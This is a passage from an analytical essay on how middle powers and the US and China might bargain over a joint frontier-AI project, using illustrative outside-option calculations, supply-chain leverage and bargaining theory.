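The claim that only the United States and China can make credible threats is about building, and a middle power's best alternative is usually something else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state values a subscription to the best American models at 80 after paying for it, and values open-weight models at 20. It thinks there is a 30% chance that it will lose the subscription and have to fall back on open models. Then F is 62:

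0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62

If a joint project offers this state 40, it should leave, although it would lose 380 by trying to build.

The calculation changes if the United States belongs to the project, because the US government might stop American companies from selling to a state that leaves. If the chance of a cut-off is 90%, F falls to 26, which is less than the 40 the state gets by staying, so it should stay. Open models account for 18 of that 26, so they are most useful to a state that would be leaving its main supplier. They also limit how badly the project can treat the state, since it would leave if it got less than 26, but they don't help it get more than the 40 it already has.

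A government can make purchased access somewhat safer. Leicht distinguishes three risks: price rises, reduced supply and a complete cut-off. Being able to switch suppliers protects a state against price rises. Reduced supply is harder to avoid because no one can stockpile AI services like oil, and a company short of compute may serve its home customers first, but buying from data centres in several countries helps. For a cut-off, he recommends secure domestic data centres for national-security work and a follower that allied states could fall back on.

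The likelihood of a cut-off is hard to judge. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them good reason to keep selling. But the US government overrode that interest in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced models.

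Open models are safer once a state has downloaded them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic machines to run open or licensed models for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost a few million more. Together, these costs are a tiny fraction of a frontier program's, but that money wouldn't pay for serving a whole economy.

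The supply of new open models is less secure. China could stop its companies from publishing them, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on access to Chinese open models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and others responded in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the trained parameters instead of relying on a website for them. They compare open models with strong encryption, which the United States tried to keep from foreigners in the 1990s. Academic papers and open-source software spread the encryption methods anyway, and the United States had largely dropped the controls by 2000.

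However, a saved copy only guarantees access to last year's model, which loses value as other states move on to better ones. A middle power could therefore credibly threaten to leave while Chinese companies keep publishing their models, but it could lose that ability within a year or two if the companies stop.

A domestic follower would give a state a more lasting alternative. If the state already had a follower worth 50, instead of the 20 from open models, and faced a 90% chance of losing American access, F would be 53. The project would then have to raise its offer from 40 to at least 53 to keep the state. That gain of 13 is much less than the roughly 40 it costs to follow for four years, but four similar states sharing one follower could gain 52 between them. A shared follower is therefore a reasonable investment, unless the United States hides its best models and the follower falls far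 behind. The states sharing it could also use it for sensitive work.

The remaining way to leave is to side with a rival. Leicht concedes that some middle powers will benefit from playing exporters off against each other, although he wants them to choose the United States over China. A rival may offer generous terms because it also gains from weakening the project.

Bargaining theory can't predict very precisely how much a state could get by threatening to leave. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* studies a seller who can deal with only one of two buyers. If one buyer values the deal at 100 and the other at 40, the outside-option principle predicts a price of 50. The paper finds that any price from 50 to 100 is possible if the parties can base their decisions on what happened earlier in the talks. If two projects want the same state, as they might want Britain, that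 state could therefore get much more than its second-best offer would suggest.

### Holding back machines and memory

A state may also supply something the project needs. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines and South Korea could withhold memory chips, even though neither could build a frontier model alone today.

Leicht's "coercion shield" is a plan for using this power. If Washington stopped selling chips to a coalition of middle powers, the coalition would withhold lithography machines and raw materials, plus memory if East Asian states joined. He considers this more promising than the usual talk of using ASML as a weapon, because the members would act together and would also put pressure on Nvidia. Without those supplies, Nvidia would soon have less to sell, which would give it good reason to lobby for the coalition.

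The demand is also modest, since the Americans would only have to keep selling chips. Leicht is betting that they would rather tolerate a project they expect to fail than risk their own supply chain.

A threat can be empty even if carrying it out would do great harm. Muthoo gives the example of a thief who steals $1 million and a corrupt policeman who catches him. The policeman could report the thief, who would lose the money and perhaps go to prison. They still split the money equally, because the policeman would get nothing by reporting him, and for the same reason a harsher sentence for theft wouldn't raise the bribe.

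The Dutch government would be in a similar position if it threatened to ban sales of lithography machines. Suppose it would lose 30 from the ban, and the better terms it wants are worth 10. The other members could safely refuse, no matter how much the ban would hurt them. The Dutch could more credibly threaten a short delay that would lose them only 2. Allies could also agree to share Dutch losses, which is a good argument for Leicht's collective approach.

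A country can prepare for a supply cut by building up stocks. Muthoo recalls that Margaret Thatcher had Britain's Coal Board store a year's worth of coal before it faced the miners' union. By the earlier estimate, American chip stocks could keep a leading developer growing for nine months or more after deliveries stopped. Withholding memory would reduce chip production sooner than a lithography ban would.

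Suppliers could still weaken an American threat to leave. Suppose the United States left a joint project with China and the suppliers refused to serve its solo program. If their refusal reduced the program's chance of success from 70% to 50%, the United States could expect to gain 1,500 alone, less than the 1,750 it would get from an even split. China would no longer have to offer it more than half. The Dutch and the Koreans might ask China for something in return for refusing.

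The United States could retaliate, for example by withholding parts for ASML's machines or by withdrawing military protection from South Korea. Supplier states also can't keep making the same threat indefinitely, because customers that fear another ban will look for other suppliers. These states therefore have bargaining power, but it seems better suited to stopping a cut-off than to winning a larger share every year.

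### What a member learns before it leaves

A middle power's chance of building frontier AI alone can rise after it joins. Its engineers learn how to manage large training runs, and it may acquire data centres it would otherwise have had to build. Suppose success is worth 4,000, and over four years the state's chance of success rises from 3% to 15% while the remaining cost of a solo program falls from 500 to 300. Building alone would then be worth 300 instead of −380, and the state could threaten to leave over terms it had accepted at the start.

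Members that send engineers or host chips will gain the most from the project. A state that contributes only money may be no better at building frontier AI after four years, and the leaders will have moved further ahead. The United States would probably learn less than its partners, because its companies already know most of the methods.

The project could protect itself by limiting what each member's staff know, as American laboratories have begun to do with their own employees. But keeping weaker members away from the training methods would give them less of what they joined for, and the project would lose some of the benefit of having the members' engineers work together.

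If members had to give up their investment when they left, the middle power would lose a stake worth 100, and leaving would be worth 200 to it instead of 300. This would make an early exit less attractive and let everyone keep sharing methods. It would also weaken the middle power's position in later disputes, so a careful government would want good terms before it paid in.

### Bluffs and public promises

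The other members don't know a state's true chance of success, and the state has good reason to exaggerate it. A government with a 3% chance would like the others to believe it has a 15% chance. Muthoo explains that when one side has private information, costly delays such as strikes can reveal it, because a party with a poor alternative can't hold out as long.

Members of an AI project could learn a lot about whether another member's threat to leave is believable before any dispute, by looking at how many chips it owns, who could stop it from getting more, and whether it has hired people who have trained large models. The threat is more believable from a state that spends heavily on its own data centres while negotiating than from one that only announces a national strategy.

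Governments can also turn a bluff into a real threat by making it politically damaging to back down. Take the middle power that gets 40 from the project and would get 26 outside. If its prime minister promises voters to leave unless the terms improve, breaking that promise might do political damage equivalent to losing 20. Staying on the old terms would then be worth only 20, so the government would leave.

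Promising voters a particular outcome is risky if several governments do it. One might promise a veto over releases while another promises never to accept one. Muthoo expects the government with the lower cost of backing down to give way, but if the cost is high for both, the talks may fail even though both would prefer a deal. Negotiating in private would reduce that risk.

### Projects with both leaders, one or neither

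When only one or two states can build alone, fewer members can break up a project by starting a competitor. But the other members have less influence over the project's terms, including its safety rules, because the leading states can do without them more easily. How these two effects balance depends on which leading states join.

| | Both leaders | One leader | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could leave and build | United States; China, probably as a follower | The leader | None at parity |
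| What a weak member could use outside | Mainly open models already published | The other leader's models | American and Chinese models |
| What gives weak members influence | Machines, materials and memory | The same supplies, plus offers from the rival | Money, sites and staff that the others would have to replace |
| Most likely cause of a break-up | A leader thinks it can win alone | The leader finds its partners too expensive | Members accept outside offers one by one |

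Weak members have the fewest alternatives in a project that includes both the United States and China. They can't play one country off against the other, and if both governments agreed to restrict open models, they might have only a saved copy of an existing model. They would have to rely on their supplies or on the rights they obtained when they joined.

The leaders themselves would stay only if the project was worth more than their separate programs combined. In the invented example, they could expect 2,800 in total separately and 3,500 together. If China's chance of succeeding alone rose above 42.5%, the separate total would pass 3,500 and no division of the project's value could satisfy both. Muthoo describes the same danger in a marriage, where both partners can improve their prospects outside it until they both prefer divorce.

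That calculation leaves out the harm a race between the two might do to them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model in which two major states or blocs can cooperate or race. An uncoordinated race brings a significant risk of disaster for both sides, such as a great-power war or losing control of the AI systems. If a race had a 10% chance of causing a loss of 5,000 to each side, acting alone would be worth 500 less to each. The value of the American alternative would fall to 1,800 and that of the Chinese one to zero.

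The outside-option principle would then give the United States 1,800 and China 1,700, compared with 2,300 and 1,200 before. Fear of racing therefore makes the project more stable and improves China's terms, but only if the United States shares that fear. If it expects to win a race safely, it will still ask for 2,300.

The paper also warns that agreements relying only on verification could be unstable if states thought others might suddenly defect. A joint project has a similar problem because a leading state could secretly prepare its own program while still a member. Inspections of large data centres would help, but they would give the other members less warning if the departing state already had the chips it needed.

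A project with a single leader must be worth at least what the leader could get alone plus what the other members could get outside it. Suppose the United States could get 2,300 alone and leads a project with ten middle powers, each of which could get 26 outside it. The project must then be worth at least 2,560. If American officials think that allied money, sites and supplies add only 200, they have no reason to offer terms that all ten would accept, because the ten would need at least 260 in total.

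China could upset this arrangement by offering better models to American partners. If that raised each partner's alternative from 26 to 40, the project would have to add 400 to the American program. The partners would then get better terms, but the project might fail if it couldn't add that much. China would face the same difficulty if it led its own project, since the United States could offer China's partners more advanced models.

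In a project with neither leader, no member could leave and reach parity alone. But all the members can buy models from the United States, which has a strong incentive to offer them good terms. In the earlier example, each would need at least 62 to stay, more than twice the 26 it would accept in an American-led project. A middle-power project would have to treat its members better than an American-led one would, despite having less compute and probably worse models. This gives Leicht a strong reason to want members to commit most of their resources at the beginning.

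Obstruction may also be a bigger problem there than departures. Muthoo finds that when neither party can do well by leaving, what each gets during a dispute determines the terms. A host country could keep using the project's models while delaying permits or withholding electricity, and the others might have to make concessions to it. Such tactics have much less effect if one party has a very good alternative, as the United States would in its own project.

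These comparisons mostly use two-party bargaining models, and larger projects are harder to predict. Osborne shows that when three or more parties must all agree, any division of the gains can be an equilibrium, meaning that no party would benefit by changing its strategy alone. The project's founding rules could therefore strongly influence who gets what. For example, majority voting would remove a small member's power to block decisions, and a guaranteed share of compute would protect that member.

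*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) also treats disagreement over a jointly owned system's behaviour as a reason to build separately. It considers two nations that can't agree on a policy for the system. Each may prefer to build its own, even though the resulting arms race would leave both with less time for safety. The paper recommends developing AI systems that are easier for several parties to own together, which in the terms used here would raise s for every member without making anyone's alternative worse.

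A middle power could seek something similar when it joins by asking for copies of the models on its own soil and guaranteed access during disputes. Both would make staying more valuable, and the copies would remain useful if it later had to leave. It should ask before it hands over its money and engineers, while the project still needs its agreement.
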